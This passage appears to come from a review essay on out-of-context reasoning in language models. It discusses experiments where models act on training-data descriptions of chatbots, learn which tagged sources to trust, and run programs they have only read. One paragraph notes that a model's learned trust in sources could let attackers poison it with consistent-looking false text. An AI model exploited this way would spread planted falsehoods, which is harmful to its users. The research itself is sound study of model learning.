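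The researchers made 693 such sets of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the combined question, with one answer that names Hay first and another that gives only the city. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. All four models learned those facts and could combine them when they wrote out the middle step. When they had to name the city without writing out that step, they did no better than chance.

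The models had seen hundreds of combined questions with direct answers, each in thirty wordings, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain this failure. The demonstrations taught them to recite and complete on new cases but not to answer directly. If the chatbot demonstrations worked the same way, the strict scores should be close to zero on everything except the fixed phrase.

The chatbots have an advantage, though, because Aardvark's task combines a new fact (Aardvark gives calling codes) with one the model knew from pretraining (Zimbabwe's code), whereas both of Russ's facts are new. Balesni and colleagues also tested this kind of combination by teaching Llama 3 8B facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language, then asking who created that language. Averaged over 17 datasets, the model gave the right answer directly about 20% of the time. It recalled the new facts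 almost perfectly and got about 65% of the questions on the known ones right, so it often failed to combine two facts that it could recall separately. Still, the training included no demonstrations of combined questions, so the 20% suggests that models have some ability to use a new fact directly without being shown how. The researchers found the contrast with their results for two new facts surprising and did not explain it.

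More recent work on transformers, the type of network behind these language models, also suggests that writing down the middle step helps a model reach the answer. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained several network designs on a synthetic corpus. A standard transformer answered almost none of the two-step questions whose middle term had not appeared in any two-step training example. Zhang and Chen then built networks that run their layers twice and pass the middle term to the second run as an input word, which is close to writing it down and reading it back. Two of the three variants answered these questions almost perfectly when the training loss covered only the answers. When it covered every word, as in ordinary language-model training, accuracy rose and then declined.

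### Demonstrations without a thinking line

In their third experiment, Berglund and colleagues removed the thinking line to stop the model from writing out its reasoning about how it should behave. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 300 descriptions of each of ten chatbots and 50 plain demonstrations for each of two of them. These numbers come from the appendix, but the main text calls the dataset identical to that of the first experiment. A control version of the dataset left out every description of Pangolin, the chatbot that speaks German.

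They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards replies that earn a high score. The prompts asked, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review, and the score for a reply $y$ was

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{is\_german}(y).$$

The first part of the reward runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a positive review. The second adds ten points if the reply is in German, which the prompt doesn't mention. The control models never found this bonus and levelled off at a score of about 0.94. The models trained on descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps and reached an average score of 9.16. The researchers ran each version fifty times, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

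Both versions contained the same demonstrations in the same format, so the difference must come from the descriptions of Pangolin. But reinforcement learning can amplify a rare behaviour, and the reward for a German reply was at least ten times the reward for an English one. The descriptions therefore only had to make German replies common enough for the training to reinforce them. Both versions also included auxiliary pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the descriptions would have had this effect without those pairs.

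Two other chatbots give more direct evidence about the effect of pairing descriptions with demonstrations. The training data described Barracuda as speaking French and included examples of it doing so. The data described Narwhal, which judged poems in the first experiment, as speaking Spanish but included no examples of that. Before reinforcement learning, Barracuda replied to this prompt in French 6.1% of the time, and Narwhal replied in Spanish 0.01% of the time. The gap mostly shows that demonstrations of French help a model speak French, though not by much. If training on Barracuda taught the model a general rule linking descriptions to behaviour, the rule had almost no effect on Narwhal.

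The reinforcement learning used only prompts that named Pangolin, so the model in effect practised a task that the first stage of training had described but not demonstrated. This made Pangolin's task something like an auxiliary task in the retroactive order, with the descriptions first and the behaviour afterwards. The rate of Spanish for Narwhal then rose from 0.01% to 0.15%, while the rate of French for Barracuda stayed about the same. Berglund and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence of a slight tendency to speak whatever language the descriptions require, but stress that the effect is very small.

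The rise in Spanish replies is too small to support a strong conclusion. Each evaluation sampled 1,024 replies, so 0.15% is one or two replies per evaluation. If the averages cover all fifty runs, Spanish went from about five replies to about 77 out of 51,200. The reported margins of error suggest that the rise is real, but some of it could come from an automatic language classifier mislabelling a few short reviews. Narwhal also began to answer in German slightly more often, so the Spanish may be part of a general drift away from English. Even if practising one description caused the whole rise, it made the model act on another in only about one more reply in 700.

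### Four conditions that would separate the explanations

A better test would keep the paraphrased descriptions of the held-out chatbots the same in every version of the training data and change only the auxiliary documents. It needs four versions:

1. **Intact pairs.** The descriptions say that Heron answers in capitals, and the demonstrations show it doing so.
2. **Mismatched pairs.** The demonstrations stay the same, but the experimenter swaps the names in the auxiliary descriptions, so that Heron's now describe what another auxiliary chatbot does.
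3. **Demonstrations alone.** Training includes Heron's replies and no description of Heron.
4. **Descriptions alone.** Training includes Heron's descriptions and none of its replies.

The explanations predict different patterns of accuracy on the held-out tasks:

| Explanation | Intact pairs | Mismatched pairs | Demonstrations alone | Descriptions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pairs teach the model to act on descriptions | High | Low | Low | Low |
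| The demonstrations teach an answer format | High | High | High | Low |
| The demonstrations help in some other general way | High | High | High | Low |
| The model could already act on descriptions | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The third condition, demonstrations alone, is needed because mismatched pairs could lower the model's score. A model that repeatedly sees chatbots contradict their descriptions might learn to ignore descriptions, and would then score lower than a model that saw no auxiliary descriptions. Intact pairs would then beat mismatched ones even if they taught nothing useful. If correct pairing helps, the model should score higher with intact pairs than with demonstrations alone.

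We can't tell from the table how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from teaching the answer format and how much comes from other general effects, such as getting the model used to playing a chatbot. To separate these, the experimenter could include examples of the wanted format in the test prompt in all four conditions, taken from chatbots outside the test. If the demonstrations taught only the format, the model trained on descriptions alone should then catch up with the models trained on demonstrations.

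The demonstrations would have to leave out the thinking line. Otherwise, "demonstrations alone" would still contain a description of each auxiliary task, and the mismatched documents would contain correct descriptions as well as wrong ones. The marking should be as strict as Turpin's, or a model that has learned to recite could be mistaken for one that acts. The experimenter should also use several prompts and replace missing documents with neutral text, so that the held-out descriptions make up the same share of the data each time.

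Berglund and colleagues ran only the first and last conditions in their first experiment, and their demonstrations included thinking lines. Models trained on intact pairs scored about twice as high as models trained on descriptions alone. This result counts against the view that the model could already do everything it showed, but the other three explanations in the table all predict it. Turpin used intact pairs throughout, and the control in the reinforcement learning experiment removed a held-out description instead of changing the auxiliary documents.

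*Out-of-Context Abduction* used no auxiliary pairs. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, one of which, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. They then trained the model in rounds on replies with more and more of these words, without mentioning Axolotl's name. Half of the words in the model's replies began with vowels after four rounds, compared with seven rounds for a model that hadn't been trained on the descriptions. GPT-4o mini showed no benefit. So descriptions alone can speed up later learning in a newer model, but this experiment doesn't test whether the model would behave like Axolotl when a prompt only names it.

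Cook and colleagues come closer to the full design in their work on programs, where they leave out whole stages of training. Among the chatbot studies, Berglund and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to using mismatched pairs. In it, two news sources conflict, and the training data supports one of them. The "demonstrations" are plain statements of the chatbot's task, and in the test the model has to state a task rather than perform one. The researchers also tried a version where the model had to act on the more reliable source's description, but the early results were inconclusive.

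## Can ordinary training teach a model which descriptions to believe?

A model's training data contains some false descriptions, and some sources are wrong more often than others. Wikipedia, for example, agrees with other documents on the same subject more often than anonymous posts on forums such as 4chan do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked whether ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to make more use of new statements from a source whose earlier statements fitted the rest of the data. They paired some descriptions with demonstrations that matched them and others with demonstrations that didn't, and put both kinds of pair into the same training run. The chatbot experiments lack this comparison.

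Krasheninnikov and colleagues originally called the effect meta-out-of-context learning. They now call it implicit meta-learning because many people found "out-of-context" confusing, according to their July 2024 summary.

### Four aliases and two tags

The data in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) is about famous people, each identified by an alias, a random string such as xyz. A definition consists of a tag, an alias and a name. If the tag were "qwerty", one definition would read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag stands for a source. It is also a random string, because the model could have learned a meaning for a real word such as "define" in pretraining. The paper illustrates the method with four aliases.

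In stage 1, a definition with the reliable tag identifies xyz as Cleopatra. Other documents contain questions about xyz, with answers that fit Cleopatra: xyz was a queen, born in the 1st century BC. A definition with the unreliable tag identifies abc as Socrates, but the answers about abc fit a different real person, who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century.

In stage 2, training continues with definitions of new aliases but no questions. A definition with the reliable tag gives bgn as an alias for Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag gives qwe as an alias for Curie. The researchers then ask the model what bgn and qwe did. Before stage 2, the model might answer "king" for both, a reasonable guess because the data includes so many royals. If stage 1 taught it to make more use of definitions with the reliable tag, it should now answer "scientist" for bgn and still answer "king" for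 qwe.

Here the definitions are the descriptions, and the questions with their answers are the demonstrations. The aliases in stage 1 correspond to auxiliary tasks, and bgn and qwe to held-out tasks. This is the proactive order, since the paired descriptions and demonstrations come before the held-out descriptions. Definitions and questions are always in separate documents. The researchers padded short documents instead of packing several into one input, so the model never read a definition just before a question about the same alias.

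The full dataset covers the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers in a large database of notable people. There are six questions about each person, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers blurred the dates into decades or centuries, because an exact date can identify a person as surely as a definition does. (Alexander the Great is the only well-known person born on 20 July 356 BC.) They then divided the 4,000 people at random:

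| Stage | Group | People | Definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable tag | 1,000 | Fits the answers | Five per person |
| 1 | Unreliable tag | 1,000 | Contradicts the answers | Five per person |
| 1 | Alias without a definition | 400 | None | Five per person |
| 1 | Real name instead of an alias | 400 | None | Five per person |
| 2 | Reliable tag | 320 | Yes | None |
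| 2 | Unreliable tag | 320 | Yes | None |
| 2 | New tag | 320 | Yes | None |
| – | Alias absent from training | 240 | None | None |

For people in stage 1, the test uses only the sixth question, which was held out of training. For everyone else, it uses all six. The score is the fraction of answers that exactly match an accepted one. After stage 2, an answer counts as correct if it fits the definition, whichever tag the definition had. A low score for the unreliable tag therefore means the model made little use of those definitions, which is sensible when a source has always been wrong.

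### The main result

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model from 2023. They trained it for twenty passes through the data in stage 1 and ten in stage 2, and repeated the experiment with twenty random seeds. Each seed had new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people into groups, so a quirk of one alias or tag can't explain the result.

After stage 1, the model answered the sixth question better for aliases with a correct definition than for aliases with no definition. It did slightly worse for aliases with a wrong definition than for those with none, so it made some use even of wrong definitions. The researchers think it simply associated the alias with the name next to it.

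After stage 2, the model was right more often about new aliases with the reliable tag than about those with the unreliable tag. The researchers call the differences in their experiments "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked directly for the person's name, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", although overall accuracy was lower. Training contained no such questions, and the gap appeared with all four wordings they tried.

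Guessing may partly explain why the gap is larger for names. A model that knows nothing about an alias can still get the gender right about half the time and has a fair chance with common occupations, but it has almost no chance of guessing one name out of thousands. The model can therefore answer many ordinary questions correctly without using any definition, which makes differences between the tags harder to see.

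The model learned to predict definitions equally well with either tag, with nearly identical training losses. The tag affected only how much the model used the definitions when answering questions. Berglund and colleagues found something similar with chatbots, where even a small model could recall a description without acting on it. Here, though, the form of the statements stayed the same, and the model's earlier training affected whether it used them.

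Stage 2 includes no questions about the new aliases, so nothing in it rewards the model for treating the tags differently. The difference must come from stage 1, which changed how the model learns from later documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary training can reach a starting point like the one MAML searches for.

### What the mismatched pairs rule out

In stage 1, the two tags have the same number of aliases, definitions of the same form and the same number of questions. They differ only in whether the definitions fit the answers. If the model had only learned the answer format or become better at answering questions in general, it would do equally well with both tags after stage 2. The same is true if it could already use definitions before stage 1, because the tags are random strings. The gap between the tags must therefore come from the match between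 definitions and answers.

But, as with swapped chatbot descriptions, the gap could have two causes. Matched pairs may teach the model to rely more on definitions with the reliable tag, or mismatched pairs may teach it to rely less on definitions with the unreliable tag. Only the first would support the idea that training on descriptions and demonstrations together helps a model use new descriptions.

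The third tag, which appears only in stage 2, gives some evidence about whether matched pairs made the model use the reliable tag's definitions more than it otherwise would. If they did, the model should do better with those definitions than with ones that have the third tag. On the naming questions it did worse, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that they are unsure how to explain this. When they trained on the data from both stages at once, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the third.

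Compared with a new tag, the two-stage result on names appears to show a penalty for the unreliable tag and no bonus for the reliable one. However, the new tag is an imperfect baseline because the model had already trained on 1,000 matched pairs before seeing it. The model may have learned from those pairs that definitions are useful, and applied this to any tag that had not proved unreliable. The new tag's novelty could also matter, for instance if an unfamiliar string at the start of a document leads to larger updates. Measuring what the pairs contribute would require training a model on the same stage 2 definitions without stage 1.

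Krasheninnikov and colleagues report one run without stage 1, in a footnote, but they changed the tags to "is" and "is not". The model used the "is" definitions more when naming the person, but not when answering questions about attributes such as the country where the person lived. So the ordinary meaning of words can produce a difference on naming questions without any pairs. On attribute questions, a difference appeared only after training on pairs. The smaller gap on attribute questions is therefore better evidence than the larger gap on naming questions that the pairs had an effect, although the runs are not directly comparable because their tags differed.

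The footnote also addresses a simpler explanation of the main result. The model may have learned in stage 1 that one tag means "is" and the other means "is not", and then in stage 2 read that bgn is Darwin and qwe isn't Curie. Krasheninnikov and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the model would learn differently from the two kinds of definition, rather than only using a tag's meaning when it can see the tag. The test questions contain only the alias, so the model can't use the tag to decide whether to believe the definition.

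They also ran a version in which the model could see the tag, by placing each definition directly before the question. The model relied on definitions with the reliable tag and ignored the others, including for aliases that were completely new to it. That is ordinary use of a prompt, and it requires no change in how the model learns. The main experiment removes the tag before the test, so the difference between the tags has to be stored somehow during stage 2. (How it might be stored is a question for the later discussion of gradients and probes.)

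*Out-of-Context Abduction* interprets the result as inference to an explanation. On this view, the answers in stage 1 are observations, the definitions are background facts, and the model infers that one source is reliable. This plausibly describes what the model learned in stage 1. But like the "is" and "is not" explanation, it needs a further step to explain why that inference affects training on new definitions that no observation confirms.

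### When the source is sometimes wrong

Real sources are rarely right or wrong every time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore varied how closely the tags followed the match between definitions and answers. They used a fraction $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{stage 1 aliases with the reliable tag and a correct definition}}{\text{all stage 1 aliases with the reliable tag}}$$

A fraction $\alpha$ of the reliable tag's definitions were correct, and the same fraction of the unreliable tag's definitions were wrong. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the experiment described above. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the tags carry no information, and the model treated them alike. The gap between the tags grew as $\alpha$ rose, as expected if the gap reflects how reliable each tag has been.

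The result for stage 1 aliases at $\alpha = 0.95$ is more surprising. Some of these aliases had a wrong definition with the reliable tag, and others had a correct definition with the unreliable tag. When asked for a name, the model used the wrong definitions more than the correct ones. The tag's past reliability influenced the model more than the five answers about the person, even though it had trained on those answers repeatedly.

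This tendency seems useful, but it sometimes misleads the model. A source that is right 95% of the time usually deserves more weight than one that is wrong 95% of the time, but here the model had specific evidence that an individual definition was false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that the same tendency could make it easy to poison a model with text that looks consistent, such as a widespread conspiracy theory. They also note that it would be useful to be able to teach a model which sources are reliable.

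They compare their stage 1 results with work by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put a fixed string in front of useful training documents and found that a model then answered questions about them better. There, usefulness depended on how many documents the data contained about a subject, rather than on whether those documents agreed. So a marker can affect how much a model learns from a document even when it doesn't indicate reliability.

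### Word order, model size and batch size

The usual order of a definition is tag, alias, name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders. When the alias came after the name, the model was very poor at naming people, and the tags made no difference. The questions give the alias and ask about the person, so this result fits the earlier finding that models struggle to reverse facts from training.

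Putting the alias before the name was not enough either. With the tag at the end (alias, name, tag), there was no gap on naming questions and a weaker but statistically significant one on ordinary questions ($p = 4.8 \times 10^{-8}$). The tag may need to come before the name to affect how the model learns the name. With the order name, alias, tag, a gap also seemed to appear on ordinary questions, but during stage 2 accuracy was falling both for the unreliable tag and for aliases that the model had never seen. The researchers suspect that this gap has a different cause.

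Descriptions of chatbots come in many wordings, so they don't depend on one order. In the alias experiment, the model reads each definition ten times in stage 2, always in the same wording. The difference between the tags therefore doesn't require paraphrase augmentation, whereas Berglund and colleagues' chatbots failed without it. An alias and a name may be easier to connect than a chatbot and a behaviour.

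Larger Pythia models were more accurate and showed a larger effect, which first became noticeable at one billion parameters. This is probably partly because the test relies on knowledge from pretraining. A model that doesn't know what Darwin did can't answer "scientist", however much it uses the definition. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and in the larger versions of GPT-Neo, an older family of open models.

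The researchers found the effect again in Pythia-2.8B, over thirty seeds, using a second dataset of about 6,900 films, books and other creative works. The effect was smaller on ordinary questions, which they attribute to the dataset being harder. Among the GPT-Neo models, it appeared only in the largest.

The main text also lists T5-3B, a model with a separate encoder for the input, among the successful replications, but the results in the appendix are too weak and mixed to count as one. When the researchers trained T5 on all the data at once, a similar effect seemed to appear, but accuracy fell during training, and they say it isn't clear what was going on. With two-stage training on the creative works, the reliable tag had no visible advantage in either stage.

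Batch size, the number of documents that contribute to each update, also affected the result. In single-stage training of Pythia-2.8B, the effect weakened as the batch grew and had nearly disappeared by 16,000 documents, almost the whole dataset. Accuracy fell on every group of aliases, so the models trained with large batches may simply have learned less, though the trend could also be a clue to the mechanism. In a smaller Pythia model trained with five seeds, the trend showed signs of reversing at a batch size of 32.

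Those runs mixed the data from both stages, as the chatbot experiments do. With an ordinary batch size, the effect was just as strong as in two-stage training, so it doesn't depend on completing the first stage before the second. The researchers still prefer two stages because in a mixed run the pairs and the new definitions can influence each other throughout training, so it is harder to conclude that the pairs changed how the model learned from the definitions.

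### Numbers and images

To test whether the effect depends on pretraining, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on a task in which each alias stood for a whole number from 0 to 99. A definition might give xyz the value 42, and the questions asked whether the value of xyz was in a list of eight numbers. There were 8,000 aliases, and those in stage 1 had twelve questions each, half with the answer "yes". Across fifty seeds, the model used new definitions more when they had the reliable tag. The effect was weak but highly statistically significant.

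The researchers mention in a caption that they could raise accuracy on unseen stage 1 questions to 99% by including more training questions for each alias, but the definitions then made no difference in either stage. With enough questions, the model could evidently work out the number without the definition, so learning to use definitions would not have helped it.

This matters for the chatbots too, because a model can also learn Heron's task from demonstrations alone. Adding more of them could therefore reduce the benefit for Pangolin. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, fifty demonstrations per auxiliary task did better than none, so demonstrations had not stopped helping at that number, but they could at some point, including for chatbots.

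The effect also appeared in an image classifier with 28.6 million parameters. Here an alias is a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits, and each cell has a hidden label. Each question highlights one digit, and the classifier has to predict its label. A definition gives the labels of all nine digits, and the tag is a pattern of black and white squares at the top of the image. When the data included at least fifty grids, the classifier did much better on questions about held-out grids if their definitions had the reliable tag. The effect grew with the number of grids.

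More questions about the same aliases eliminated the effect in the number task, while more aliases strengthened it in the image task. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that a model would learn more about using descriptions from many auxiliary tasks with a few demonstrations each than from a few tasks with many demonstrations. The original chatbot experiment had only three auxiliary tasks.

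The image task is only partly like the chatbots, because its definitions contain all the answers. The classifier only needs to reproduce the right part of a definition, much as GPT-3 could reproduce Quokka's fixed phrase. Questions about famous people are harder in this respect. The definition of bgn contains nothing about science, so the model has to combine it with what it knows about Darwin, just as it has to combine Aardvark's description with its knowledge of calling codes.

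### Two news sources

In their second experiment, Berglund and colleagues studied how GPT-3 handles sources that differ in reliability. They wrote descriptions of sixty fictitious chatbots, without paraphrases, in which TechNews and BusinessNews disagreed about what each chatbot does. For forty of the chatbots, the training data also stated the task without a source, in agreement with one of the two. The other twenty had only the conflicting descriptions, and the researchers tested whether the model would state their tasks according to the more reliable source.

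The researchers varied how often the unattributed statements agreed with TechNews. They averaged each result over five fine-tuning runs:

| Statements that agree with TechNews | Answers that match TechNews | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| 90% | 100% | 0 points |
| 75% | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | 60% | 7 points |

In the third condition, a model that copied the proportions in its training data would have matched TechNews 75% of the time. GPT-3 matched it 92% of the time, so it mostly gave the answer of the source that was right more often. One would expect this if GPT-3 had learned a modest preference for that source and gave its most likely answer each time.

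Neither source was more reliable in the last condition, so the 60% suggests that GPT-3 may have slightly preferred TechNews for other reasons, perhaps because the name sounds like a better source on chatbots. TechNews was the more reliable source in every other condition, so any such preference would have raised those scores. This preference can't account for the rise from 60% to over 90%, but running the experiment with the names swapped would have removed the problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided it by using new random tags for every seed.

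The test is also easier than the questions about famous people. GPT-3 only has to repeat one of two descriptions, and the unattributed statements show it how. It could succeed by learning that statements without a source use the content of TechNews articles, without connecting that content to anything else it has learned. This may be why the experiment worked without paraphrases, even though GPT-3 could not act on unparaphrased descriptions.

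Models may have other cues for choosing between conflicting statements, such as when they learned each one. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of aliases, one after another. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell aliases in the first set from aliases in the last with over 90% accuracy. After some extra training, the model itself could report when it had learned about an alias, with about 80% accuracy. A model could in principle use this information to favour newer information over older, though the experiment didn't test whether it does. The study used a more recent model than the experiment with reliable and unreliable tags, but didn't repeat that experiment.

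### Believing a description and acting on it

A model could learn which source about Pangolin is reliable and still reply in English. *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, an introductory guide, lists source reliability as a case where a model "believes" an assertion more readily because of its source.

The questions about famous people require more than recall, because the model has to use a definition to answer questions that the definition doesn't mention. But every definition has the same form and supports the same six questions. Stage 1 trains the model to go from an alias to a person and from the person to an attribute, a thousand times, with correct definitions. Stage 2 requires the same steps for a new person. The chatbot test requires the model to generalize further, because training on Heron's capital letters doesn't include any of the steps needed to give a calling code.

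Berglund and colleagues tried to make GPT-3 act on the description from the more reliable source, but their results were inconclusive. The model had to both choose the right description and act on it, and it often failed to act even when there was only one description.

Even training designed to make a model learn better from documents may not carry over to new material. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) uses an explicit meta-learning objective to train a model to answer questions after fine-tuning on a relevant text. Meta-learning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, led to minor to negligible improvement on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages. If explicit meta-learning transfers poorly between two collections of text, implicit meta-learning on aliases may not transfer to descriptions of tasks.

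A stronger test would use the reliable and unreliable tags with instructions instead of names. In stage 1, the demonstrations would show chatbots with the reliable tag following their descriptions and chatbots with the unreliable tag doing something else. Stage 2 would describe new chatbots, some with a new tag, whose tasks differ in kind from all the earlier ones. The prompts would ask these chatbots to respond without writing out their reasoning. If the model followed the descriptions with the reliable tag more often than the others, and more often than a model that had skipped stage 1, the matched pairs would have taught it to act on descriptions as well as which ones to believe.

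## Can a model learn to run a program it has only read?

To answer as Aardvark, a model has to take one step beyond the description, which is to recall the calling code of the country in the prompt. Running a computer program can take many steps, each using the result of an earlier one. A model that runs a program correctly on new inputs must therefore have stored more than a link between a name and a kind of answer. Cook and colleagues' study of such programs is the most direct test so far of whether pairs help with tasks that take several steps.

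A program's source code is a description, because it states what the program does with any input without giving the result for a particular one. An execution is a demonstration, because it gives that result. The researchers call a model's ability to run a program after training on its code alone "Programming by Backprop". The name refers to backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each parameter should change in training.

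They released the work in June 2025 and later revised it for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The first version mostly used Llama 3 models from 2024 and was meant to help explain why training on code seems to improve a model's general reasoning. The revised version mostly uses Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, and focuses more on how few documents a model needs. Both versions also include experiments on GPT-4o.

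### Two invented functions

Suppose the training data includes a function called Trellip, which adds six to a number and drops any minus sign from the result:

```python
def Trellip(x):
    t0 = x + 6
    return abs(t0)
```

Trellip is an auxiliary task. One training document contains a request for a Python function that applies Trellip to a number, followed by this code. Other documents contain a question about what Trellip returns for a particular input, followed by the answer. For −10, a worked answer would be that −10 plus 6 is −4, and removing the minus sign gives 4.

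A second function, Vondar, is a held-out task:

```python
def Vondar(x):
    t0 = 3 * x
    if t0 > 10:
        t0 = t0 - 4
    return abs(t0)
```

The training data for Vondar includes the request and the code, but no question about any input. The test then asks what Vondar returns for 5 and for −5, without the code in the prompt. For 5, the right answer is 11, because three times 5 is 15, which is above 10, so the function subtracts 4. For −5, it is 15, because −15 is not above 10, so the function skips the subtraction and drops the minus sign. A model that had learned only that Vondar triples a number and drops any minus sign would answer 15 to both questions, which is right for −5 but wrong for 5.

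The model can answer with or without chain of thought. With chain of thought, it writes that three times 5 is 15, then that 15 is above 10, and so on until it reaches 11. This resembles reciting a chatbot's task before performing it. Without chain of thought, the model has to produce "11" immediately, and only this is out-of-context reasoning in the strict sense.

### The two losses and the two orders

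The losses for a single description and a single demonstration, which the opening section gave, add up over a set of functions $F$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}}(\theta; F) = -\sum_{f \in F} \log p_\theta(s_f \mid c_f), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{run}}(\theta; F) = -\sum_{f \in F} \; \sum_{(x, y) \in E_f} \log p_\theta(y \mid c_f, x).$$

Here $s_f$ is the source code of function $f$, $c_f$ is the text that refers to it by name, and $E_f$ is its set of executions, each with an input $x$ and an answer $y$. If the answers include chain of thought, $y$ contains both the written steps and the result. $A$ is the set of auxiliary functions and $H$ is the set of held-out functions. The test depends on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{run}}(\theta; H)$, which no stage of training lowers directly.

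The proactive order goes as follows:

1. Start from a pretrained model that developers have already tuned to follow instructions.
2. Fine-tune it on the code and the executions of the auxiliary functions, lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}}(\theta; A)$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{run}}(\theta; A)$.
3. Fine-tune the resulting model on the code of the held-out functions, lowering only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}}(\theta; H)$.
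4. Ask it for the results of the held-out functions on particular inputs.

In the retroactive order, the model reads all the code before it sees any executions:

1. Start from the same kind of model.
2. Fine-tune it on the code of all the functions, lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}}(\theta; A \cup H)$.
3. Train it to execute the auxiliary functions, either by lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{run}}(\theta; A)$ or by reinforcement learning.
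4. Give it the same test.

In the proactive order, the model is trained to run Trellip before it first reads Vondar's code, whereas in the retroactive order it reads that code before any training has shown it what such code is for.

### Random arithmetic

For their main experiment, Cook and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 small Python programs. Each turns one whole number into another using ordinary arithmetic, remainders, comparisons, loops and if-statements. They generated equal numbers of programs of each length, measured as the largest number of operations a program carries out on any input. Inputs run from −50 to 49. The questions are short word problems, so the model has to recognise which program a problem calls for as well as run it.

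The main experiment uses 100 auxiliary and 100 held-out programs, with thirty executions for each auxiliary one. The first stage of the proactive order therefore contains 100 pieces of code and 3,000 executions, and the second contains 100 further pieces of code. In the revised version, the model goes through each stage five times. The results on the held-out programs were:

| Training | Auxiliary code | Auxiliary executions | Held-out code | Accuracy on held-out programs |
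|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Zero |
| First stage only | Yes | Yes | No | Negligible to low |
| Second stage only | No | No | Yes | Negligible to low |
| Both stages | Yes | Yes | Yes | 37% for Qwen3-14B |

The result in the second row was almost inevitable, because after the first stage the model has never read Vondar and can only guess. The row is still useful as a check that the questions don't give the programs away and that practice with other random programs doesn't make guessing much easier.

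Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the pairs. In both, the model has read the held-out code. Without the first stage it could do almost nothing with that code, and with the first stage it got more than a third of the answers right. This result is much clearer than the rise from 17% to 36% in Berglund and colleagues' chatbot experiment, where a single fixed phrase could account for most of the 17%. This experiment also has a hundred held-out tasks instead of seven, and the researchers generated them at random rather than choosing ones that were likely to work.

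Another training run might give a somewhat different figure. In the June 2025 version, the researchers trained each model once, because of the cost, and calculated error bars from sixteen sampled answers to each question. The revised version calculates them the same way. These error bars show how much one trained model's answers vary, but not how much results vary between training runs. That is a reason to distrust small differences between conditions, but it gives little reason to doubt a rise from near zero to 37%.

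Models ran programs more reliably when the code was in the prompt than when they had only seen it in training, so weak arithmetic can't explain all of the shortfall after training. The calculation is the same whether Vondar's code is in the prompt or was only in the training data, so the extra errors in the second case come from failures to store the code or to retrieve it for the question.

Models were also less accurate without chain of thought, but they still got some answers right, and larger models did better. To answer "11" immediately when running Vondar on 5, a model has to retrieve the function, compute 15, compare it with 10 and subtract 4 before it produces its first word. The intermediate result, 15, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The 37% probably includes answers reached with written steps, so it overstates how well the model does on the strict test.

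Models could also run two programs in a row that they had read separately, for example by putting a number through Vondar and the result through Trellip. The Qwen3 models needed chain of thought for this, while GPT-4o had some success without it. Balesni and colleagues found that GPT-4o did no better than chance when it had to combine two new facts without chain of thought, but their task was different. A question about two programs names both of them, whereas a question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse leaves out the spouse's name. GPT-4o may be able to combine two things it has learned when the prompt names both, but not when it must recall the first to identify the second.

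### Code, prose and the wording of requests

The researchers also described the programs in ordinary English. One of their own programs, Blaankle, doubles a number and removes any minus sign, and its English version is a single sentence. Models learned to run programs better from code than from English descriptions, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

This is somewhat discouraging for the chatbot case, since Pangolin's task is described in prose. Cook and colleagues suggest that prose is wordier and more ambiguous than code, or that pretraining has made models better at reasoning from code. Ambiguity seems unlikely to be the main problem with a sentence as simple as Blaankle's. Pretraining is a more likely explanation, because the web contains a lot of code next to its output, but few texts that define a made-up word for an arithmetic procedure and then show it carried out.

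The weakness with prose also affects one use that Cook and colleagues propose, which is to align a model by training it directly on written principles for its behaviour. In the first version they refer to formal principles, which fits the results, but developers usually write such principles in prose. The researchers attribute the weakness to scale and representation, and think future models may overcome it. They also point out that developers could first translate prose into something more structured.

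Varied wording was essential here, as it was for the chatbots. Berglund and colleagues rewrote the description up to 300 times, while Cook and colleagues left the code unchanged and varied the request before it, for instance by asking for a Python function that solves a problem or saying that one needs an implementation. In the June 2025 version, each piece of code appeared thirty times, with different requests and opening phrases before it. The revised version samples one of twenty request templates for each instruction.

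So the model doesn't need many statements of the same program. Always putting the code after the same words in training seems to hurt, presumably because the model then learns to produce it only after those words. A word problem about Vondar begins differently from a request for Vondar's code, but the model still has to retrieve the code to solve it. The same could be true of Pangolin, in which case some of the benefit of 300 paraphrases came from varying the words before the mention of German. An easy test would be to repeat the chatbot experiment with a fixed description and varied lead-ins, but nobody has done this.

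### More programs and more executions

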